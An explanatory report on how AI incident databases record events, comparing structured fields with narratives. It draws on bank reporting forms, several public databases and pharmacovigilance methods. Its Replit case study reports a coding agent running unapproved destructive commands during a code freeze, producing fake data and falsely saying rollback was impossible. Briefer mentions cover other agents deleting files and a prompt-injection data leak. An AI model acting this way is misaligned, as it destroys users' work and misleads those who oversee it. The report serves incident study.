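# Structured and free-form reporting in AI incident databases

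## Incident reports, fields and narratives

An AI incident database collects records of events in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused harm, or appears to have contributed to it. Some of the information is structured, meaning that a reporter or editor has filled in a fixed field, such as the date or the type of harm, often by choosing from a list. The rest is free-form description, written in someone's own words. Most reporting systems contain both, and the balance between them affects how easily analysts can count incidents and investigators can find out what happened.

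Incident reporting is much older than AI. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, draw lessons from healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, where organisations collect reports to find root causes, spot trends and prevent repeat failures. Data quality varies a good deal. In healthcare, they found, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Transport has investigative boards, which look for root causes and base safety measures on what they find.

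The case for doing the same with AI is that developers test a system against only the failures they can anticipate. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that once the system is in use, people attack it, use it in unplanned ways and encounter behaviour that no test covered.

### The basic terms

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or appears to have contributed to it. For example, in 2023 a fake AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, and a financial news site reported it. The US stock market dipped briefly before experts exposed the fake.

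A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Outsiders can find it hard to tell a near miss from an incident. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States withdrew Tessa, a chatbot for healthy-eating tips, because it reportedly gave advice that could harm the people it was meant to help. This was an incident if someone followed the advice and fell ill, and a near miss otherwise, but readers of a news story about the withdrawal may not be able to tell which. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that volunteers help to edit, avoids this problem by accepting any "alleged harm or near harm event". Laws and official bodies differ on what counts as an incident, and several exclude near misses.

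A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit, whether or not it has caused harm. For example, a shop's chatbot might reveal one customer's orders to another when a request is worded a certain way. The vulnerability exists from the day the shop switches the chatbot on, even if nobody ever finds that wording.

A *report* is one submitted or published account of an event, and a *record* is a database's entry for one incident. Ten news stories about the Pentagon image would make ten reports and one record. In September 2023, by Dixon and Frase's count, the AIID held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents, about five per incident. Counting reports as incidents would measure press attention as much as harm.

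A *field* is a named slot in a form or record, such as "date" or "type of harm". A *schema* is the full set of fields, along with the answers each one allows and which ones a reporter must complete. A schema for chatbot incidents might require a date and one of eight types of harm, but leave the model's version optional. Even a date needs a definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that "end date" in the European Commission's reporting template could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

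A *narrative* is an account of the event in the reporter's or a journalist's own words. For Tessa, it might be a user's description of what she asked, what the chatbot answered and what she did next.

### From an event to a published figure

Reporting starts when a person or an automated monitor detects that something has gone wrong. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

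Someone who notices an incident fills in a form or publishes an account. In *AI Incident Collection*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Frase and Dixon distinguish three kinds of reporting. Under mandatory reporting, a law or regulation requires an organisation to report certain events, usually to a government agency. Voluntary reporting leaves the choice to the organisation or individual, often with guidance on what to include. In citizen reporting, journalists, researchers, campaigners and members of the public watch for incidents and report them. Mandatory schemes produce more consistent data but are inflexible. Citizen reports are the messiest and seldom explain how a failure happened, but Frase and Dixon consider them likely to catch unexpected harms.

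Next an editor turns one or more reports into a record, deciding whether the event belongs in the database and whether a new report concerns an incident already there. In *coding*, a person or a model then assigns the record to categories from a *taxonomy*, an ordered set of categories such as kinds of harm or causes of failure. Whatever fits nowhere else goes into a *residual category*, usually labelled "other". Analysts then count the coded records, and the operator publishes some of the results. Frase and Dixon recommend different levels of access, so that the public sees summaries and trends while regulators can read the root-cause analysis of a single case.

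Structure can enter at any of these points, as the table sets out.

| Stage | Free-form version | Structured version |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | A user writes an account, or a journalist publishes a story | A company picks answers on a form |
| Record | An editor writes a summary | An editor fills in date, developer and place |
| Coding | The account stays unclassified | A person or model assigns categories |
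| Counting | An analyst reads the accounts and describes a pattern | An analyst totals the records in each category |
| Disclosure | The operator publishes the account | The operator publishes totals or selected fields |

Database designers can therefore choose between structured and free-form reporting separately at each stage. The AIID takes in news stories, which are free-form, and its editors add categories afterwards. A regulator may instead collect fields at intake, with a narrative attached. The order matters because coders can add categories to a narrative years later, but they can't recover details that a reporter never wrote down if all they have is a ticked box.

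### Two bank reports

Frase and Dixon illustrate what is at stake with American banking, which has used a rigid form and a looser one side by side for decades. Their account is brief and wrong in places, so it needs checking against documents from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives both forms.

The rigid form is the Currency Transaction Report (CTR), which goes back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. It covers only cash, although Frase and Dixon, who call the law the "Bank Security Act", describe the form as covering any transaction above $10,000. According to FinCEN's *Notice to Customers*, a bank must file a report when cash transactions (coin or paper money) by or on behalf of one person total more than $10,000 in a day. The bank doesn't have to judge motive, so it reports a car dealer's honest takings in the same way as a drug trafficker's.

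A trigger this clear is easy to avoid. Someone with $18,000 in cash can deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Thursday, and neither deposit reaches the $10,000 limit. This is called structuring, a term unrelated to structured data. Congress outlawed it in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986 (FinCEN, 2016). The penalty is up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both, and FinCEN warns that it doubles if the sums exceed $100,000 in twelve months. But the ban does not help a bank report a split deposit, because the form starts at $10,000.

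According to FinCEN's timeline of the law, reporting suspicious activity became compulsory in 1992 because law enforcement needed more information on suspicious transactions. This led to a separate report, the Suspicious Activity Report (SAR). The SAR replaced an older set of Criminal Referral Forms, as Freis, a former director of FinCEN, explained in a speech. The CTR remains in force, although Frase and Dixon's phrase "move to the SAR from the CTR" suggests that the SAR replaced it. Under FinCEN's current filing instructions (2026), a bank must file both reports if it handles more than $10,000 in suspicious cash, and only the SAR if the amount is $10,000 or less.

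Much of the SAR is also structured. It has 95 numbered items, including ten groups of tick-boxes for types of suspicious activity, such as fraud, money laundering and mortgage fraud. The filer must tick at least one box, and each group ends with an "other" box and a space for text. One box is labelled "Transaction(s) below CTR threshold", so the standard way of evading the older form is now a category on the newer one. The filer must then write a narrative, which FinCEN calls critical to understanding the activity. The narrative has some structure too, because there is a checklist of points to explain, such as who benefited and whether the transaction was completed or only attempted.

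Frase and Dixon judge the SAR "messier and harder to use and analyze" but "much better at catching new problems". The first claim is plausible, since a narrative takes longer to read than a number. The second conflates two differences between the forms, their format (fields or text) and what triggers a filing. A CTR depends on an amount, while a SAR depends mainly on whether the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" wrongdoing. Criminals who split their deposits exploited the CTR's trigger. Adding a large comment box to the CTR would not have caught them, because nobody would have filed the form.

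The SAR also has thresholds. It is compulsory from $5,000 for most institutions and generally from $2,000 for money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, although anyone may file voluntarily below that. Reporting thresholds are set by policy, and in 2026 officials were changing or reconsidering them in both directions. Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026) reported that an order for the southwest border required certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000 through $10,000. The same month, PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported that the Treasury was considering higher thresholds for both reports.

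A later episode involving AI is better evidence for the value of text. Starting in 2023, banks filed a growing number of SARs describing suspected deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Many of the schemes used forged identity documents to get past a bank's checks on new customers. The SAR has no tick-box for deepfakes, even in its April 2026 version, so a bank that suspects one has to say so in text. In November 2024, FinCEN (2024) published an alert that described the pattern and listed warning signs. FinCEN also asked banks to put the key term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in the narrative and in a short text field near the top of the form.

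Here the descriptions came before the code. Once banks use the key term, an analyst can find and count the reports with a simple search, and FinCEN does not have to redesign the form. The episode shows that narratives can include information for which the form has no category. It does not prove that narratives alone revealed the problem, since FinCEN also drew on public reporting and information from law enforcement.

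Frase and Dixon also credit the SAR with categories that FinCEN updates as new trends emerge. FinCEN has revised the categories before. In one notice, it proposed removing some items and told filers they could still enter the old terms in the "other" text boxes. But the April 2026 revision of the instructions lists no change to the categories, and for deepfakes FinCEN used a key term instead of changing the categories.

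### Analysable and meaningful data

The bank example illustrates a general distinction between analysable and meaningful data. Frase and Dixon call data analysable when it is consistent and understandable, with definitions that its labellers and analysts can share. They call it meaningful when it captures all the information that the collector's goals require. They say that the two conflict only sometimes, typically because context and detail are hard to organise neatly.

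These are not just other names for fields and narratives, because whether data is meaningful depends on the goal. A regulator counting the crashes that involve a particular driver-assistance system may need only one well-defined field, and a thousand vivid narratives would be useless to it if they omitted whether the system was on. The SAR uses both forms, which suggests that a designer need not choose between them. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues list how to balance the two as an open problem in both reporting and analysis.

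It helps to break the trade-off into claims that evidence could support or undermine.

Fields make incidents easier to count only if different people reporting the same event choose the same answers, and if most events fit one of the available answers. Researchers can test the first condition by giving the same cases to several coders and measuring how often they agree, and the second by checking how much of a database is filed under "other". A total based on inconsistent answers is still easy to produce, and can therefore mislead readers more than having no total.

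An operator can make fields more private by deleting a name or replacing an exact date with a year, whereas a narrative may identify someone through a passing detail. But fields can also identify people. The SAR that banks file has fields for a suspect's address, date of birth and taxpayer number, and a law against disclosure keeps them private. Editing the fields protects privacy only if an outsider cannot work out who was involved from those that remain.

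Narratives are also said to catch new kinds of failure. Evidence for this would be a failure that appeared in written accounts before any form had a category for it, as deepfake fraud did, and that someone noticed by reading those accounts. But Sidhu and colleagues caution that open questions with little guidance can draw uninformative answers, and a vague paragraph is no better than a ticked "other" box at revealing a new problem.

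## How public AI incident databases turn accounts into records

Public AI incident databases mostly work from accounts that someone else has already published, such as news stories, court filings and posts by the people affected. They differ in how they turn those accounts into structured fields and in how much of the original wording they keep. Volunteers and staff do this work by hand at the AIID, as do editors at the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The Agent Incident Registry (AIR), published in September 2026, covers only AI agents, which are systems that act through tools, for example by running commands or sending messages.

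One well-known event helps in comparing the databases. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database during what Fortune (2025) called a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems. When Lemkin asked the agent what had happened, its replies described unauthorised commands and "a catastrophic failure on my part".

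The replies also indicated that nobody could undo the deletion. But the technology news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that returns an app and its database to an earlier checkpoint. Replit recovered the data, according to an article about its chief executive's version of events, reproduced in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Anyone writing a record of the event therefore had to decide how to describe the loss.

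### The AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which asks people to do so even if they doubt that the event qualifies. A submission is normally a link to a public document. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) prefer primary documents such as court filings and regulators' notices, then independent journalism. They accept a first-hand social media post when it is the only direct evidence.

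The editor first enters the source as a report, using a form with fields for its address, title, authors, publication date, retrieval date and text. The editor also marks it as an incident or an "issue", the AIID's term for a hazard or concern that has not yet led to a qualifying event. In the text field, the editor enters the complete article without advertisements or menus. Atherton and McGregor treat this step as preserving evidence and tell editors not to paraphrase, summarise or "improve" the story. The original narrative therefore stays in the database, whatever fields editors add later.

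The editor then creates an incident record or updates an existing one. The record has a title, a date and a neutral description of about 500 characters. It also names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (whoever put the system to use), the parties harmed or nearly harmed, and the systems involved. Atherton and McGregor set a standard for each field but do not list which ones the software makes compulsory. They do require that an editor be able to identify a specific event, an AI system, a causal role for that system and a harm or credible near harm, with at least one source to support them.

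The causal test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. This includes a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one that detects its own fault and shuts down, because the safeguard worked.

Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a later lawsuit or official inquiry counts as another report on the same incident, just as a second news story does. The AI Incident Database groups five press reports on the Replit deletion under one number, *Incident 1152*. The incident page shows the opening lines of each report, and each report also has its own page.

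Two years after the AIID's launch, its review queue held a backlog of submissions that did not meet the criteria for an incident. In response, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed two more categories, the issue and the variant. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms, and editors group it under that incident. Variants do not need to have appeared outside the AIID, so they are one way for an unpublished account to enter the database. In the same month as the Replit deletion, Google's Gemini command-line tool reportedly deleted a user's files. This was not a variant because the system was different, so the editors gave it its own number and linked the two incidents as similar.

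The newest record on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page on 21 September 2026 was Incident 1697. Incidents are numbered serially, and the true count may be lower because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates. According to its fundraising post in early 2026, the database held over 5,000 reports. Growth in the database is a poor measure of how fast incidents are happening. Atherton (2026) counted 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026, but some came from working through older news, including a concentrated collection of reporting from Kosovo.

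### Unclear boundaries and missing facts

The rule of one record per event works well for a deleted database, but less well for harms that build up over years. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents to find the cases that were hard to handle with the database's method.

The main example of an incident that is hard to date and count is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The incident would start when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, but that date is unclear. The end of the harm is just as hard to date because many children went into foster care. Editors could also treat the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

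The 2026 guide ranks the dates that editors can give a record. Editors use the date of the harmful event if they can find it, then the date when harm first occurred, and so on down to the publication date of the main source. Nearly every record therefore has a date, but the dates mark different kinds of events. Editors explain unusual choices in an editor's note, which an analyst who downloads only the date column will not see.

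Popular products pose a different problem because one system can fail thousands of people in the same way. Paeth and colleagues note that car crash reports often lack the technical details needed to tell the crashes apart, so investigators group them together. Even a small error rate in a widely used chatbot could produce more incidents than editors could enter one by one. Variants are meant to help with this.

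Some alleged harms fall on society as a whole. Incident 348 concerns claims that YouTube's recommendations showed election-fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer suffered harm. Paeth and colleagues chose to include such cases, though they admitted that these are among the hardest to compare with others. The 2026 guide appears stricter. It tells editors to file a source as an issue if it describes only an aggregate risk or statistical disparity, with no identifiable events.

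Paeth and colleagues also argue that no reporting system can eliminate uncertainty. Some facts are unavailable to outsiders, such as how a company configured its model. Others are unavailable even to the company, because it kept poor logs or someone destroyed them. Causation is also uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. A law requiring companies to report would therefore fill only some of the gaps. The argument is sound, but a database built on news coverage cannot show how large the remaining gaps would be.

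They advise recording uncertainty. The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, an optional set of labels on the AI Incident Database (AIID), marks each cause as "known" or "potential". The database's core fields express doubt mainly through words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly", so readers can see the doubt, but it is lost when incidents are counted.

When nobody knows who developed or deployed a system, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to name a broad class, such as "scammers", or to leave out the tag. They discourage the tag "Unknown" because it distorts totals. In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene found "unknown" listed as the deployer in 23 AIID incidents, more than Amazon or OpenAI (*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, 2025). Leaving the field empty avoids this distortion, but a reader then cannot tell whether the sources lacked the information or the editor never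 checked.

### The AIAAIC repository

AIAAIC also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. Agarwal and Nene submitted an incident to each database to see how the process worked, and found the two procedures similar. The published records look different because AIAAIC's are in a Google Sheet with one row per entry.

The row has more columns than an AIID record. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists columns for the country, sector, system name, technology, purpose, "media trigger" and any problems with transparency. It does not mark any column as compulsory. The harm columns, which only premium members could see, separate external harms (to individuals, society or the environment) from internal ones (such as financial or legal damage to the organisation).

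AIAAIC gives a description and links to the full story on the publisher's site, but none of its columns holds the original account. Anyone who wants to reclassify an old entry therefore needs those links to still work, whereas an AIID user can go back to the stored text.

AIAAIC's scope is also wider. One entry concerns smog from the gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI, and another concerns waste from a Microsoft data centre. Agarwal and Nene object that these are not AI incidents, since no AI application caused the harm. That is true under most definitions, but AIAAIC's full name also includes "controversies", and pollution from data centres reasonably fits that heading. Because of this difference in scope, AIAAIC's total can't sensibly be added to another database's.

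The AIAAIC repository held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, the latest figures that Agarwal and Nene give. Serial numbers are a poor guide to a repository's size. For example, Agarwal and Nene counted 905 incidents in AIAAIC in May 2024, but one of the entries they cite from the same period is numbered 1449.

### The OECD's automated monitor

AIM starts with news articles from Event Registry, a commercial news-monitoring platform. It took no public submissions when Agarwal and Nene examined it in 2024. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the platform processes over 150,000 articles a day. Elsewhere the OECD describes 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day, so the scale is uncertain.

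Event Registry's software then groups articles about the same happening into a cluster, called an event. An AIID editor does the same job when deciding whether a story belongs to an existing incident. This grouping matters just as much to the total, because AIM would count the same happening twice if the software split its coverage into two clusters.

Next, the system classifies the event as an "incident" if it involved actual harm, or a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to harm. AIM's explanations also mention categories for updates on earlier events, beneficial uses and unrelated news. The system then writes a summary of a few sentences and an explanation of its classification, both marked "AI generated". It adds labels such as industry, affected group, type of harm and the AI's task. The page lists the news coverage, but the summary replaces the original wording.

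The explanation lets readers check the label against the summary, and the two do not always match. In a November 2026 entry in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the summary describes attacks by hackers in Hyderabad "resulting in significant financial fraud", but the explanation for labelling the event a hazard is that "no actual harm or incident has occurred yet". A human editor would probably have checked the article to find out which was right.

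AIM's fields do not appear to be compulsory either, since the page omits any label that the system has not assigned. On 12 November 2026, seven of the first sixteen entries included a level of autonomy, meaning how far the AI acted without a person's approval. The other nine included no level and no reason for its absence.

On that date AIM listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, over eleven times the AIID's highest incident number. Much of the difference may come from scope. AIM's recent hazards included a German official's forecast of job losses over 15 years, Norway's restrictions on new data centres and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. Under the AIID's guide, forecasts without an event are presumed to be out of scope. AIM's method has also changed. The OECD's *Event Registry data* page describes a separate procedure for entries from before November 2024, so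 a trend that crosses that date may partly reflect the new method.

### The Agent Incident Registry

AIR takes the opposite approach to AIM, with few records and many fields about how each event unfolded. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) argue that general databases rarely record what someone testing an AI agent needs to know: what triggered the failure, what the agent could access and whether any safeguard was in place.

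The registry's team searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Many described the same event, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. The team quarantined another 52 leads because it could not retrieve a source for them, and none of the registry's figures include them.

Members of the public can also suggest an event to the Agent Incident Registry by sending a link, a sentence about what the agent did and a contact address. According to the registry's submission page, staff then retrieve the source, copy a sentence from it, fill in the fields and assign a permanent number.

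Every record in the registry needs a retrieved source and a verbatim quotation that establishes the event. The quotation lets a reader quickly check that the source supports the record. But as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, it proves only that the source made a claim and does not confirm every detail. A sentence reporting that Replit's customer had permanently lost his data would have passed this test. The registry rates 457 records as high-confidence and the other 30 as medium-confidence because the team could not obtain the original sources for those 30 and had to use secondary reports. The registry publishes short excerpts instead of whole articles, so it keeps less of the original narrative than the AIID does.

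AIR's compulsory fields cover which part of the system was involved, how autonomous the agent was, what triggered the incident, who acted, what safeguard existed, if any, and whether it worked. Another field records whether a real party suffered harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. AIR includes this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. The registry's 487 records therefore include cases with no documented harm.

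A compulsory field in AIR must have an entry, but the entry can be "unknown". For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not reveal whether a safeguard worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. An "unknown" entry shows readers exactly where journalists' reports lack a fact, which an empty field in the AIID or an absent label in AIM cannot do. Kumar and colleagues exclude fields with too few answers from their analysis.

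One curator assigned or settled the original labels, and a second person checked all 487 records. The second reviewer could see the first one's choices, so the check could catch mistakes but could not measure whether two people would independently agree. On its website, the Agent Incident Registry (2026) describes a larger role for software, with a rule engine that classifies each record before a curator reviews it. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how the registry portrays agent failures. They planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running when they completed the dataset in September 2026.

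### The Replit deletion in three databases

The AIID, AIM and AIR all have entries for the Replit event, and the table shows how they differ.

| | AIID | AIM | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 18 July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Basis | Five press reports | A cluster of news articles | At least one retrieved source, with a quotation |
| Loss | "Significant data loss", with recovery delayed | "Permanent data loss" | "Real data loss" |
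| Autonomy | No core field, but a tag for "AI agent systems" | No level given | Semi-autonomous |
| Account of the failure | Destructive commands during a freeze, then fake data and a false claim about rollback | A malfunction that harmed property and business operations | Several consequential commands without approval for each |

The biggest disagreement is about whether the data loss was permanent. The explanation in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", which conflicts with the later report that Replit recovered the data. The AIID's description is better because it records that the agent "incorrectly claimed rollback was impossible, delaying recovery", so readers learn that the loss was temporary and what prolonged it.

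A field that recorded only whether data was lost would show none of this, because "yes" is correct in all three cases. A field for reversibility would capture it. AIR's scheme has one, but Kumar and colleagues found that too few sources covered reversibility for them to analyse it.

The entries also treat the fake data differently. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025), one of the AIID's five reports, said the agent "apparently tried to cover up" what it had done. AIM's summary omits "apparently" and states that the agent fabricated data to hide its error. The AIID's editor wrote only that the system reportedly produced fake data, and a machine-assigned label on the same page classes the event as unintentional. The news reports did not settle the hard question of whether a program can try to hide something, but because the AIID keeps them, readers can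 see where the idea of a cover-up came from.

Autonomy is central to this event because the agent ran commands that nobody had approved. AIR classes it as "semi-autonomous" because Lemkin had delegated the coding task but did not approve each command. Kumar and colleagues base this label on what the agent did in the event, not on how the product is advertised. AIM gives no autonomy level for Replit and lists the system's tasks as "content generation" and "interaction support/chatbots", neither of which suggests a program that can delete a database. AIM did assign a level, "low-action autonomy", to a 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes. A search of AIM by autonomy level would therefore return that incident but miss the Replit one.

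The AIID's record wrongly lists products and types of product as developers and deployers. Alongside Replit, those fields name "vibe coding platform", "Replit AI agent" and "AI agent systems". Under the October 2026 guide, editors should list these as implicated systems instead, and correcting older records is a high priority. Until someone corrects this record, any count of developers that includes it will be too high.

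### Six compatible fields

Databases can differ widely in how they record a single event, and combining whole databases is harder still. Agarwal and Nene compared the columns of the AIID and AIAAIC in 2024 and found only six that matched: the incident's number, title, description, date, deployer and developer. Only the AIID recorded who was harmed, while only AIAAIC had columns for country, sector, technology, purpose and several other features. Agarwal and Nene could therefore list the most affected sectors and countries for AIAAIC but not for the AIID.

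The count of six shared fields may be too high. Fields with the same label may hold different information, and the AIID's ranked fallback dates are not necessarily what AIAAIC means by the date an event "occurred". Agarwal and Nene's later comparison shows only five shared fields, because it no longer lists AIAAIC as having a summary of the incident. AIAAIC has a "description/links" column, but whether that counts as a summary is a matter of judgement.

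In other ways the comparison understates what the AIID contains. The later paper marks it as having no link to a news article, although the AIID is built on news articles. This is because the comparison covered only the incident fields, and the AIID stores the links with its reports. The AIID also had some data on sectors and locations through an optional taxonomy from CSET, the Georgetown centre, but by 2024 this covered only 214 incidents.

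In January 2025 Agarwal and Nene proposed a standard schema to replace these separate designs. It has 30 fields, four of which hold details about the submitter and sources and would be hidden from the public. By their count, the AIID already had seven of the 26 public fields and AIAAIC had 18. Six were in neither database: the application's version, the severity and causes of the incident, and separate entries for harm to property, mental health and human rights. The schema keeps a free-text summary of up to 250 words.

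A common schema would make it much easier to merge databases and compare totals, but it would not supply missing facts, as AIR's many "unknown" entries show. Neither the AIID nor AIM gives a version number for the Replit agent, so that field would probably be blank in a converted record. The proposal also has no field for autonomy, safeguards or access to tools. Agarwal and Nene designed their accompanying taxonomy for telecoms, energy and similar infrastructure, and its causes of failure include missed maintenance alerts and misconfigured settings. The closest category for the Replit incident is probably "human-related AI errors", which covers design flaws and failures of oversight.

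The AIID has changed since the comparison, but it has not adopted the schema. Its editors now fill in a field for implicated systems, which neither of Agarwal and Nene's papers lists. This field partly matches AIAAIC's column for system names, so the two databases arguably now share seven fields. Older records may lack it, since Atherton and McGregor's 2026 guide does not require editors to research it whenever they update an entry. The guide's core fields still do not include country, sector, severity or cause. Paeth and colleagues had also planned to align the AIID's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but the guide still uses "issues".

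There is less evidence about AIAAIC. In September 2026 Kumar and colleagues summarised its coding as covering risk, harm, sector, system and governance. The 2024 columns covered broadly the same subjects, but the summary is too short to show whether AIAAIC has changed any of them.

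## What fixed fields let analysts count

With fixed fields, an analyst can sort hundreds of incidents by system, cause and harm, then compare the groups. Whether the comparison is meaningful depends on how the database's editors defined a single record, merged duplicates, chose categories and marked missing facts.

### Counting units and duplicates

The counting unit in the Agent Incident Registry (AIR) is a record, which can cover a single event, a campaign, a coordinated security advisory or one vulnerability. A malware campaign with thousands of downloads therefore counts once, as does the deletion of one customer's database. If a researcher discloses a vulnerability and criminals later exploit it, AIR adds a second record only if the exploitation has its own source and raises a separate question about harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that giving every record equal weight does not mean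 that each one affected the same number of people.

There is no agreed rule for counting AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues' list of open problems includes whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes to many people. Suppose a chatbot gives 200 people the same dangerous advice, and the database also holds 50 unrelated incidents with one victim each. Dangerous advice makes up about 2% of the total if editors count the failure once, and 80% if they count every victim.

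Once editors have chosen a unit, they need to avoid counting the same event twice. Drug safety research shows in detail how hard this is. Patients, doctors and drug companies all report suspected side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the agency can receive several reports of one patient's case. For *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025), FDA staff checked 2,297 reports by hand and found that 901 (39%) were duplicates, belonging to 237 sets. The largest set had 21 reports of the same case. The sample came from 12 safety reviews that the team selected, so the rate may not hold for the whole database.

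Duplicate reports often differed in their fields. Only 39 of the 237 sets had reports that matched on all seven items the team compared, which included age, sex, country, the suspected drugs and the coded reaction. The coded reactions matched in 29% of sets. The narratives were much more alike. On a software measure of similarity with a maximum of 1, the median score was 0.87 for pairs of duplicates and 0.48 for random pairs of other reports.

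That gap overstates how well the narratives distinguish duplicates, because many of the random pairs came from reviews of different drugs. When Janiczak and colleagues compared reports within the same review, the median for non-duplicates rose to 0.67. A cut-off that caught 92% of the duplicates then wrongly flagged 30% of the other pairs.

Combining fields and text works better, though still imperfectly. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a new method for finding duplicates in the World Health Organization's database of 44 million reports. The method gives more weight to a match on a rare drug than to a match on paracetamol, and it extracts dates from free text. Of the pairs it flagged, 92% of those involving vaccines were real duplicates, compared with only 54% of those involving other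 drugs.

Software or staff can propose links based on shared identifiers, quotations, dates and similar titles. AIR is small enough for a person to check these links, and its curator reviewed every one proposed among its 602 candidates. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, merging duplicates cannot reveal how many events nobody disclosed.

### Shared categories and missing values

Shared categories let analysts cross-tabulate records, or count them by two fields at once, such as type of system and type of harm. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to put every incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID) into the same sets of categories. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of these incidents from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. An analyst would struggle to find either pattern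 in thousands of news stories. The labels are somewhat uncertain, though, since two experts in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) often disagreed about severity.

A share can rise because one kind of incident became more common or because another became rarer, so analysts need the totals too. Totals can also be misleading. The AI Incident Database (AIID) charts the delay between each incident and its first report, and this delay makes the latest months look quieter than they were. Atherton, an AIID editor, told TIME that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

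The OECD tries to allow for press interest by dividing the number of incidents in its monitor, AIM, by the number of AI-related news events its system detects. It reports that this share has fallen, although an OECD conference presentation, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), described the share as stable, perhaps because the presentation covered a different period. But a surge of stories about AI investment would lower the share even if the number of incidents stayed the same. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) more carefully describes its 14 themes as gaining or losing media coverage.

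Missing values can distort a cross-tabulation because software often drops empty cells without notice. AIR's explicit "unknown" entries prevent this. Of its 487 records, 390 are marked "unknown" for whether a safeguard worked. Readers can therefore see that even if the safeguard failed in all of the other 97, the failure rate across the registry could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

Flagging doubtful answers, rather than just picking one each time, also lets readers see how much a result depends on disputed labels. AIR flags 113 records in which it is debatable whether the agent itself acted or, for example, a person acted on its output. Of all records labelled as agent actions, 33% involved realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. When Kumar and colleagues reassigned the debatable records to produce the lowest and highest possible shares, they got 27% and 42%.

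### The reporting odds ratio

Analysts can also use fields to check whether one system appears unusually often with one kind of harm. Drug regulators routinely do the same with drugs and reactions, comparing the number of reports that link the two to the number they would expect if there were no connection. In *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026) explain that the expected number has to come from the other reports in the database, because everyone in the database took a drug.

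In an invented example, an AI incident database holds 1,100 reports, 100 of which concern system A, a chatbot. The harm in question is dangerous medical advice.

| | Dangerous medical advice | Any other harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| All other systems | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

In the whole database, 130 of the 1,100 reports (11.8%) list this harm. At that rate, about 12 of system A's 100 reports would list it, but 30 do.

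The reporting odds ratio expresses this difference as a single number. For system A, the odds that a report names the harm are 30 to 70. For all other systems they are 100 to 900. Dividing the first by the second gives:

(30 × 900) / (70 × 100) = 3.9

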